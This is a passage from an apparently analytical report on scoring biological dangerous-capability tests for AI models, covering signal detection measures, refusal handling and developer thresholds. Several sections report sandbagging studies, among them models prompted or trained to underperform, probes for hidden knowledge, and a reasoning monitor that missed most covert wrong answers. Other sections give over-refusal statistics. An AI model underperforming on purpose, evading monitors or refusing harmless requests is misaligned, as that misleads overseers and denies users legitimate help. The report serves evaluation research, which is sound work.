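The ground truth in this experiment is whether the model could produce the right answer unaided, so 0.26 measures how well multiple choice predicts generation. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but hadn't produced the right answer. That is a serious fault in a test of generation, but in a test of discrimination some of those cases show the ability being tested. Others come from guessing, clues or trying each option in the problem, and the agreement figure doesn't separate them from the first group.

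Answer matching also worked on questions with answers in words. Two people graded free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and the best matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On the GPQA questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when the tested models had to write their own answers, and some models changed rank.

The method needs questions with a single right answer that a model can identify without seeing the options. Filtering for these removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get wrong answers accepted by answering vaguely or listing several possibilities. For some tasks, such as writing a proof or a program, many answers are right, so matching is the wrong approach.

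Answer matching gives a generation score, so it counts a refusal as a failure unless the tester records refusals separately. This limit matters more than the previous one for dangerous capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records refusals separately for World-Class Biology, an open-answer test. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 4.9% of the time. Excluding refusals instead of counting them as wrong raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth among 13 models.

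Models tend to score lower with open answers than with multiple choice, but it can be hard to say by how much. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, mostly replaced multiple choice with open answers, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46%. It also made the tasks more realistic, for instance by requiring models to find the source paper, so the change in format explains only part of the fall.

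### All-or-nothing marking in the Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT makes guessing difficult in a different way. The Beam report describes the recommended format, in which each question has four to ten statements, any number of which may be true. The model must list the letters of all the true statements, and it gets the mark only if its list matches the reference exactly. Blind guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time.

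Exact matching turns a forced choice into a series of yes-or-no judgements, each of which depends on the model's criterion. Suppose a question has two true statements and three false ones, and the model judges each independently. To get the mark, it must accept both true statements and reject all three false ones. The probability of this is H² × (1 − FA)³, where H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate.

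Observer A, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, would score 0.80² × 0.80³, or 33%. Observer B, with rates of 0.50 and 0.046, would score 0.50² × 0.954³, or 22%. They discriminate equally well, but B's score is a third lower because B is more reluctant to call a statement true.

The effect depends on how many of the statements are true:

| True and false statements | Observer A | Observer B |
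|---|---|---|
| 1 true, 4 false | 33% | 41% |
| 2 true, 3 false | 33% | 22% |
| 3 true, 2 false | 33% | 11% |
| 4 true, 1 false | 33% | 6% |

Caution raises a model's score when most statements are false and lowers it when most are true. A developer could therefore change which of two equally knowledgeable models scores higher by changing the proportion of true statements. Real judgements are unlikely to be independent, since knowing one fact may let a model judge several statements. These percentages therefore illustrate the problem rather than predict VCT scores.

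The same rule affects the human scores that developers use for comparison. SecureBio, which developed the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise. Someone could score that low while judging each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, if the judgements were independent. If the experts were more or less willing than a model to call a statement true, part of the difference between their scores would come from response bias.

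Exact matching also magnifies small faults in the test. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If the reference answer is wrong about one statement, a model that judges every statement correctly scores zero on the question. Formatting faults can also make a correct answer score zero. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and Beam's testers had to remove it so that the program wouldn't treat valid answers as missing.

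Testers could fix much of this without rerunning the test. Each answer contains a judgement on every statement, so testers can calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate over all the statements and report d′ and c beside the exact-match score. They would need to separate refusals first, because a program that reads a refusal as an empty list would count it as a rejection of every statement. The Beam report doesn't count refusals separately for the VCT.

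### An option to decline

LAB-Bench lets a model decline by choosing "Insufficient information". Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share on which it doesn't decline, and precision is the share of those that it gets right. It follows that

accuracy = precision × coverage

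Models A and B in the opening example had the same accuracy. If B had declined its 40 questions in this way instead of refusing, its coverage would have been 60% and A's 100%, which would have shown the difference in their behaviour.

Precision doesn't measure discrimination alone, because it usually rises as a model becomes more selective. On LAB-Bench's hardest questions, about planning DNA cloning experiments, Rodriques found that some models achieved above-chance precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, though they couldn't work out any of the answers. High precision with low coverage may only mean that a model can tell which questions are easy.

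When a model declines to answer, testers could learn more by asking it to choose one of the remaining options anyway. If its accuracy on these forced choices is well above chance, it had useful evidence on questions it declined, but if it is at chance, declining was reasonable.

Some current systems rarely decline to answer, so the extra measures add little. *LabCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for carrying out laboratory protocols, reports results on LAB-Bench's 108 public questions about faulty protocols. The system had an accuracy of 0.86 and a precision of 0.88, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures imply that both declined only about 2% of the questions. The difference in accuracy is about three questions, too few to show which system is better.

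### The case for keeping multiple choice

O'Brien and colleagues defend multiple choice as a standardised and scalable way to measure a model's knowledge. It also works on base models, which haven't been trained to hold a conversation. A program marks the same answer the same way every time, so testers can compare versions of a model over months without worrying that the grading has changed.

Multiple choice has less of a cost advantage than it used to. Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of testing 17 models and found that answer matching was no more expensive than multiple choice, and sometimes cheaper. Replies to multiple-choice questions were longer because models often solved the problem first, then went through the options when their answer didn't match any of them. Multiple choice is still much cheaper when a program reads only the probabilities of the answer letters.

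A stronger argument for multiple choice on hazardous topics is that models rarely refuse WMDP's questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues attribute to the questions' generally benign content. Multiple choice may also detect knowledge that open-ended questions miss. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reversing a question made it harder for models to recall the answer but no harder to choose it from a list. A developer who used only open-ended questions could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacked the fact.

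Chandak and colleagues, despite their criticism of multiple choice, suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, because a model that did well only on answer matching might be exploiting the matcher. For a hazardous-knowledge test, reporting the model's score when it sees only the answer options would also help. A score of 50% on a four-choice test is weak evidence of hazardous knowledge if the model also scores 46% without seeing the questions.

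Guessing and clues raise scores on ordinary four-choice tests, so a score near chance is fairly good evidence of poor discrimination if the options were shuffled, the model was able to reason and it rarely refused. A low exact-match score on the VCT is weaker evidence, because an overly cautious model could get one despite discriminating well.

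## Refusal and deliberate underperformance as response bias

A model that knows the answer to a test question may refuse to give it, or may give a wrong answer on purpose. Multiple-choice questions prevent most refusals but don't stop deliberate wrong answers.

Refusing the right requests is a detection problem too. The model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the formulas for d′ and c apply in the same way:

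| | Judging answers | Judging requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Accepts a right answer | Refuses a harmful request |
| False alarm | Accepts a wrong answer | Refuses a harmless request |
| Positive c | Reluctance to accept | Reluctance to refuse |

A model can be good at answering questions but poor at judging which ones are hazardous, or the reverse. It may know the answer to a harmless textbook question but refuse to give it because the question mentions a virus, or it may recognise that a question about a pathogen is hazardous without knowing the answer. A capability test is meant to measure whether the model can answer, but refusals can also lower its score.

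### How prompts move the refusal criterion

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured refusals in 13 models under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests, 600 harmful and 250 harmless, under every system prompt.

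The choice of prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for the criterion (c) and 0.080 for discrimination (d′). Partial η² is the variation due to one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that put answering first to 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. With a d′ of 2.4, about the average for these models, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

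The two η² values exaggerate the contrast. d′ is the difference between z(H) and z(FA), and c is half their sum, so independent errors in the two rates give d′ four times the error variance of c. A shift of the same size therefore explains a smaller share of the variation in d′. The gap between answering-first and refusing-first prompts was 0.25 standard deviations for c. The largest gap that Gupta and Tanwisuth report for d′ was 0.21 standard deviations, between answering-first prompts and those that demanded evidence.

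The consistency of the shifts is stronger evidence for their conclusion. The criterion moved in the same direction in every model, while d′ rose in some and fell in others. More detailed prompts also lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

The evidence on frontier models is limited because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests. In a comparison of all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the prompt family still had a larger effect on the criterion (0.215) than on discrimination (0.060). But only eight of those requests were harmful, which is too few to rank the three models, since a single extra refusal would raise a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

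The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. A small language model sorted the replies into six kinds, and the analysis counted only outright refusals as refusals. A clarifying question or a safe alternative in response to a harmful request therefore counted as a miss. A human rater checked 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the final label on 72.

### Refusal rates and discrimination between requests

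A refusal rate alone doesn't measure how well a model tells requests apart. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. The requests in each set described the same kind of task, but the target was benign, borderline or dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful applications). The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests.

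Weidener and colleagues also ranked the models by Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but the seventh-highest refusal rate.

J is a better measure than the refusal rate, but it still depends on the criterion. A model with a d′ of 2.4 has a J of 0.77 at an unbiased criterion but only 0.38 if c is −1.5, because it then refuses most harmless requests as well. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. A more cautious criterion could have caused much of that fall without any loss of discrimination.

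Refusals may also come from the service around a model rather than the model itself. Nearly all strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the service issued them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of biosecurity risk assessment by AI agents, counts model refusals and provider blocks separately. Separate counts are useful for a capability test because training a model not to refuse won't remove a separate filter.

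### The same questions with and without options

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse questions they could answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B all 3,668 WMDP questions, once with the four options and several times as open questions. Llama refused about 10% of the open attempts, including some questions it refused more often than not, and Qwen refused about 1%. When given the options, both models almost always chose a letter, even for questions they usually refused in open form.

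The models' multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they refused in open form as on questions they always answered, and refusals did not correlate significantly with correct choices. In several subject areas, Llama was at least as accurate on the questions it usually refused. Refusal therefore did not indicate ignorance in these models.

These results suggest that model B in the opening example, which refused 40 of 100 questions, would have done about as well on those 40 as on the rest. The evidence is limited because the two models tested are small and Qwen refused few questions, picking the right letter on 40 of them and a wrong one on 27. The options in WMDP also contain clues, which may have raised accuracy on every group of questions and hidden differences in knowledge. And a model that picks the right letter might not have answered the open question correctly.

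### Scoring the letters, or removing the refusals

Dombrowski and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with altered versions that rarely refused. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Under likelihood scoring, which takes the most probable answer letter even if the model would refuse, the original and altered versions had nearly the same accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, so the refusals had obscured a large difference in knowledge between smaller and larger models.

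Dombrowski and colleagues also multiply accuracy by the compliance rate to estimate what a model would reveal in use. For most of the original models, this estimate stayed below 0.05 at every size, even though knowledge grew with size. The estimate is a reasonable summary of a public product's behaviour, but a poor trigger for safeguards because it is lowest when the existing safeguards work.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should test models both before and after adding safety measures, which few did at the time. The researchers had no access to unrestricted versions of the leading models, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately in the public versions. They used multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions as a lower bound on knowledge, and measured willingness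 with 39 dangerous open-ended requests.

| Model | Accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

These models are long out of date, but the results show that two models with similar knowledge can refuse at very different rates. The results can't show whether GPT-4o had a higher criterion for refusing or was worse at recognising dangerous requests, because there were no harmless requests for comparison.

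Likelihood scoring needs a list of options and normally excludes written reasoning, so it doesn't suit open questions or long agentic tasks. A helpful-only model can attempt both, but removing refusals may damage other abilities. A grader rated some of Dombrowski and colleagues' altered models 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on answers to harmless trivia questions. This damage did not show up in their WMDP accuracy, so comparisons between a helpful-only model and the public model should include harmless open questions.

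### Accuracy on answered questions

If refusals remain, the tester can leave them out of the score. With N questions, K right answers and R refusals, three figures are worth reporting:

- raw accuracy = K / N
- accuracy on answered questions = K / (N − R)
- possible range = K / N to (K + R) / N

For model B, the raw accuracy is 35%, the corrected accuracy 58% and the possible range 35% to 75%. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. It covers only the uncertainty about the refused questions. Because B answered just 60 questions, the 58% also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. On a four-choice test, B would get about ten of the 40 refused questions right by blind guessing, so it would probably score at least 45% if it tried every question.

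Benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong so that a model can't raise its accuracy by avoiding hard questions. This rule makes sense when developers want high scores, but it rewards refusal in a dangerous-capability test, where a low score may spare the developer extra safeguards. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which tests AI agents on pathogen genomics, excludes refusals from its pass rate and reports the shares of correct, incorrect and refused runs, which is a better way to measure capability.

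### When the refused questions are different

The corrected score assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. This is a selection problem, because the model's refusals determine which questions count. As an example, the table gives results for four text benchmarks from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), with the possible range calculated from the paper's figures.

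| Benchmark | Refused | Raw accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 80–97% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65–85% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 58–70% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 67% (4 of 6) | 0.4–99.7% |

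The correction is useless on RareBench, since six answers can't represent 1,122 cases. It is more believable on MedQA. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused, so most of those questions weren't especially hard. Other models' scores on the refused questions are a useful check, though a question that is easy for them could still be hard for the model under test.

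Okonkwo and colleagues compare Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on the full set. They conclude that Fable 5 matched or beat the other models wherever it answered. A fair comparison would score every model on the questions that Fable 5 answered. Until someone makes that comparison, Fable 5's lead of 0.6 percentage points over GPT-5 on MedQA is weak evidence for that conclusion.

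Refusals also clustered by subject. Basic-science questions made up 92% of the MedQA questions Fable 5 refused but only 45% of those it answered. This problem could be worse in a dangerous-capability test, because if a model refuses the most hazardous questions, its corrected score will mostly measure its knowledge of the least hazardous ones.

The tester can correct for subject by calculating accuracy within each one. Suppose model B's test had two subjects with 50 questions each:

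| | Refused | Right | Answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 5 | 33 | 45 | 73% |
| Subject 2 | 35 | 2 | 15 | 13% |
| Total | 40 | 35 | 60 | 58% |

Giving the two subjects equal weight, as in the full test, produces an estimate of 43% instead of 58%. The 43% estimate is better if refused and answered questions within a subject are equally hard, but that is still an assumption, and the estimate for the second subject depends on only 15 answers. The possible range remains 35% to 75%, and only getting the model to answer more questions can narrow it.

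Scoring only the items a model doesn't refuse can distort d′ as well as accuracy. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models screened 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Their hit and false-alarm rates exclude these refusals, so they cover only about half the set. If refusal counts as a "toxin" response, Opus 4.8's refusals alone give a d′ of about 1.5. Excluding them therefore discards evidence that the model could tell the two kinds of sequence apart.

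### Wrong answers given on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to correct for than refusal. Testers can see refusals and leave them out, but a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an ordinary mistake.

Deliberate underperformance also corrupts any discrimination score based on the model's choices. Observer A from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.68, would get 88% on a two-option forced choice. If it always picked the option that seemed false, it would get 12%, and an AUC calculated from its reversed verdicts would fall from 0.88 to 0.12, even though its knowledge would be just as good. If it did this on only some of the questions, its score would fall somewhere in between and could be mistaken for weak knowledge.

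A score far below chance can be a sign of knowledge. Clinical psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 50 two-option questions right, and has about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer. The test is much weaker with ten options, because blind guessing would get only about five out of 50 right and would get none right 0.5% of the time.

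Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to underperform, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None scored below the 10% chance rate in any subject. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, and its accuracy fell, for example from 27.4% to 16.6% in physics.

Two of the models could avoid right answers under a different instruction. When they were asked for the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell to as low as 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. A score this far below chance is strong evidence that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a score at or above chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

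Llama's wrong answers had a simpler cause, an extreme preference for the letter E, which a tester can detect by counting how often the model chooses each letter. In a follow-up with 2,000 questions, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that the right answer moved to a different letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% of the questions right when E was correct but only 4.3% when A was, compared with 38.0% overall when it wasn't told to underperform. But the evidence comes from one small model following an explicit instruction to underperform, and Cacioli didn't measure how often models that weren't underperforming would show the same preference.

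### Looking for the answer inside the model

A scoring function based on a model's internal states may still work when the model's choices are misleading. Dingeto (2026) tested one on multiple-choice questions in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. Dingeto took questions that a model answered correctly when cooperating, and calculated the average difference between its internal states at the right option and at the wrong ones. On a new question, the option whose internal state lies furthest in the direction of that difference is the one the model appears to recognise as correct.

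When eight open models were prompted to hide their knowledge, this method identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions outside their knowledge, it did so only 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. On three models that researchers had trained to hide abilities, its accuracy was 85%, 93% and 90%. After unlearning (training designed to remove knowledge), its accuracy on one model fell from 85% to 39%, about the same as on questions outside the model's original knowledge.

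Dingeto then measured how well the method separated questions whose answers a model was hiding from questions it couldn't answer. The AUCs for the three trained models were 0.72, 0.89 and 0.85. Adding information from the models' outputs raised the last two to 0.93 and 0.90. At an AUC of 0.72, the method would rank a hidden answer below an unknown one in 28% of pairs, so it is unreliable for judging any single question. Detecting hiding also requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training, and the method failed on a model Dingeto had trained to defeat it.

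Methods of this kind can also fail on a particular model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal. They did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUC of 0.63, and detected only 5% of its false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The AUC rose to 0.93 when an example of the model's underperformance was included earlier in the conversation. This is encouraging, but a tester who already had such an example would need the probe less.

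### Recovering hidden ability

Elicitation can raise a score without establishing why it was low. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew what each model could really do. They made two kinds of model, one designed to be harder to elicit. Prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task only fine-tuning recovered it in the harder-to-elicit kind. Success with prompts on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the same prompts would bring out a model's full ability on open-ended tasks.

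Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind test of whether evaluators could find underperforming models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team, which couldn't train the models at first, classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and flagged all three models that didn't underperform. Once it could train them, it classified two correctly, still fewer than guessing would get on average.

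A later method did somewhat better on the two underperforming models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. With this add-on, the two models reported underperformance more often than any of the honest models in the comparison, but they didn't identify which tests they had underperformed on.

Restoring performance was much easier than identifying the underperforming models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored every underperforming model to its full score. Examples from other tasks didn't, and neither did training the models not to refuse. A helpful-only model may therefore still underperform deliberately. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from models trained to hide them behind a password than from models that underperform without being trained to.

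The same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models, which made it unreliable for detecting deception. These gains are less of a problem when deciding on safeguards, because one example can hardly teach a model virology. A large improvement after fine-tuning on one example suggests that the model already had most of the ability and was either hiding it or needed a better demonstration of the task. In both cases, the higher score is the one to compare with the cut-off.

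## The measures and cut-offs developers use now

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed results from biological tests of their newest models at the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The tests include multiple choice, written answers, long tasks and numerical predictions, so a single decision about safeguards depends on tests of both discrimination and generation. Some cut-offs are human scores, one is another program's score, and several come from asking experts what would worry them.

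OpenAI and Anthropic each have two biological thresholds, and the pairs are similar. Under OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, which is close to Anthropic's CB-1. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention, which is close to CB-2. Anthropic has matching tiers in the framework it uses to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each company treats its model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

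### Tests for the lower threshold

The table lists the automated tests for CB-1 and High. Scores in brackets count refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Form | Model | Cut-off | Origin of the cut-off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select every true statement | Mythos 5.1 | 22.1% | Average of expert virologists | 58% |
| VCT | Select every true statement | Astra | 31% | About the 80th percentile of expert virologists | 55.8% (63.1%) |
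| Tacit knowledge | Four-option multiple choice | Astra | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| ProtocolQA | Short written answers | Astra | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | Astra | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Two long virology tasks | Many steps with tools | Mythos 5.1 | 0.80 | Chosen by Anthropic | 0.81 and 0.87 |
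| DNA screening | Design task | Mythos 5.1 | 10 of 10 targets | Chosen by Anthropic | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic's cut-off for the VCT is the score of an average expert, while OpenAI's is the score of a strong one. A model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's cut-off and below OpenAI's. Current models score so far above both that the difference no longer matters, but for the same reason the VCT can no longer show which model is closer to being dangerous. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the test, the order of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, but if the cut-off had been 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

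The VCT is mainly a test of discrimination, though its all-or-nothing marking lets response bias affect the score. The tacit-knowledge test is a cleaner forced choice, but Astra refused 16 of its 60 questions, judging by the gap between its two scores. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, so it passes if the tester excludes refusals or counts them as correct, and fails if the tester counts them as wrong. OpenAI counts them as correct, which gives the highest of the three scores, and notes that some of the large jumps in reported scores come mostly from safety training rather than new ability.

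ProtocolQA is the only High test that Astra failed, and the question format probably matters. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into open ones, and Astra scored 41% on them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83% on LAB-Bench's public multiple-choice questions of this kind. Clues in the options and lucky guesses explain some of that gap. Experts would presumably also do better with options, so the 54% cut-off can't be applied to the multiple-choice version. Still, whether a model like Astra passes may depend on whether the developer has it choose answers or write them.

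Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first long virology task, just above the cut-off of 0.80. Anthropic does not report a human score that the cut-off is based on, so it is hard to say what the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 would mean in practice. The DNA screening test measures whether a model's designs would get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run. It has a worse problem, because its automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs with no biological function. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

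OpenAI counted three of its four tests as passed and treated Astra as High. It thinks two of those three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may no longer be able to measure improvement, and it is considering retiring them.

### Predicting laboratory measurements

For the higher thresholds, both companies rely heavily on tasks in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments. The model can't have memorised the answers, and grading requires no judgement.

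| Task | Model | Measure | Cut-off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus-shell packaging | Mythos 5.1 | AUC | Score of a protein language model | Above |
| Virus-shell packaging | Astra | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| RNA, predicting function | Mythos 5.1 | Rank correlation | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above |
| RNA, designing sequences | Mythos 5.1 | Function of the best design | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above |
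| Effects of changes to a human protein | Astra | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Virus–host interactions | Astra | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus and its host | Astra | Log-likelihood loss (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Mythos 5.1 passed all its tests and Astra failed all its tests, yet both companies concluded that their model had not reached the higher threshold. The virus-shell task shows how this can happen. Both companies use a version from Dyno Therapeutics and compare their model with ESM-2, an open protein language model (one trained on protein sequences rather than text).

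Anthropic gives its model 1,000 altered virus shells and no labelled examples. The model assigns each one a probability of packaging properly, and the AUC measures how well these probabilities separate working shells from failed ones. The cut-off is the AUC from a simple use of ESM-2. OpenAI supplies 5,000 labelled examples and asks for predictions on 1,100 new sequences. It scores them by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. ESM-2 scores 0.288, and OpenAI set its cut-off at more than twice that, on the advice of experts inside and outside the company. Astra scored 0.528, which is well above the ESM-2 score but below the cut-off.

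Anthropic's cut-offs therefore work as an early warning, and a model that reaches one is examined more closely. OpenAI set its cut-offs near the level that experts would find alarming, and concluded from four scores below them that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. A misleadingly low score does more harm under OpenAI's approach, because no later step in that argument would correct it.

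The RNA task scores both discrimination and generation. The model gets a set of RNA sequences with measurements of an undisclosed property. It first predicts the measurements for other sequences, then designs new sequences to score as high as possible on that property. The human comparison group is 57 people whom Dyno has tested since 2018. Mythos 5.1 passed both parts. On prediction, it also beat the 90th-percentile human, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic compares the average attempt with the cut-off, which is fair to the human participants but may understate what a user could get by running the model repeatedly and testing the results.

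Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it eight graded reports of an older model's attempts and 24 hours instead of two, so its two-hour score was a lower bound on its ability. Earlier models had gained little or nothing on overall prediction.

### What R² and log-likelihood add

Unlike AUC and rank correlation, two of OpenAI's other measures depend on the size of the predictions as well as their order. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean, so always predicting the mean scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The predictions are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 14 and the squared deviations to 2, so R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6.

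A model could therefore fail the R² cut-off even though it ranks protein variants very well, and a laboratory may need only the ranking to decide which variants to make first. Astra's R² of 0.40 could reflect poor ranking, badly scaled predictions or both. Reporting a rank correlation as well would distinguish between these explanations.

The log-likelihood loss also mixes discrimination with calibration. In the evolution task, the model scores every mutation that could appear next in a bacterial virus and its host, and the loss is lower when the model gave more probability to the mutations that did appear. If the loss is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the public version of Astra, at 13.13, would have needed to give those mutations about 42 times as much probability to reach 9.40. The helpful-only version, at 12.58, would have needed to give them about 24 times as much. Poor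 calibration alone is unlikely to explain such large shortfalls.

OpenAI reports the better of the two versions' scores on each task. The helpful-only model did better on two of the three tasks that both versions have scores for, but worse on the protein task (0.35 compared with 0.40). Removing refusals evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score, even on tasks where refusal seems to be a minor problem.

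### Cut-offs from expert surveys

OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set cut-offs for the protein, virus–host and evolution tasks. For the evolution task, it also considered a simple statistical forecast from past mutations. OpenAI calls all three cut-offs preliminary and says they are difficult to set.

A survey of this size leaves some sampling error. If the experts' answers for the protein task had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval around an average of 0.60 would run from about 0.51 to 0.69, and Astra's 0.40 would still fall below it. A mistake that the experts share would be more serious, and surveying more of them wouldn't correct it. No one has seen whether a model with an R² of 0.60 on this task helps to develop a weapon, so the experts have no outcomes to learn from. Human baselines avoid that guesswork, but they show only whether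 a model does better than most specialists on a test, not how much danger follows.

### Two tests that OpenAI retired

The first retired test gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which ones would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the model wasn't told this. The 30% cut-off came from an earlier survey of 20 experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and Astra scored 0.0% in both its public and helpful-only versions.

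Picking one protein at random would score about 20%. A score of zero suggests that Astra was usually giving some other kind of answer, such as naming several proteins or none, so it is weak evidence of how well Astra could rank them. This is a problem of criterion, like the one in the VCT. OpenAI retired the test partly because some intermediate versions of the model had worked out the number of true binders from a label in the test software containing "single_true". That clue turned five yes-or-no judgements into a forced choice, so a model could have gained many points without knowing any more biology.

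In the second test, the model designed DNA sequences to bind particular proteins, and its designs competed with those of Ledidi, a freely available design program. OpenAI set the cut-off at a 90% win rate, and Astra won 11.3% of the time. Another program judged the designs by predicting binding, with no laboratory measurement. OpenAI worried that a better score might only show that a model had learned to reproduce that program's mistakes. The replacement tests all use experimental data, but they all test prediction, so none of the Critical biology tests now scores a model's own designs.

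A model could also score low on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Nothing in the results suggests that Astra did this on the biology tests, where its scores were mostly close to those of its predecessor, but the monitor can't provide much reassurance that it didn't.

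### What kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2

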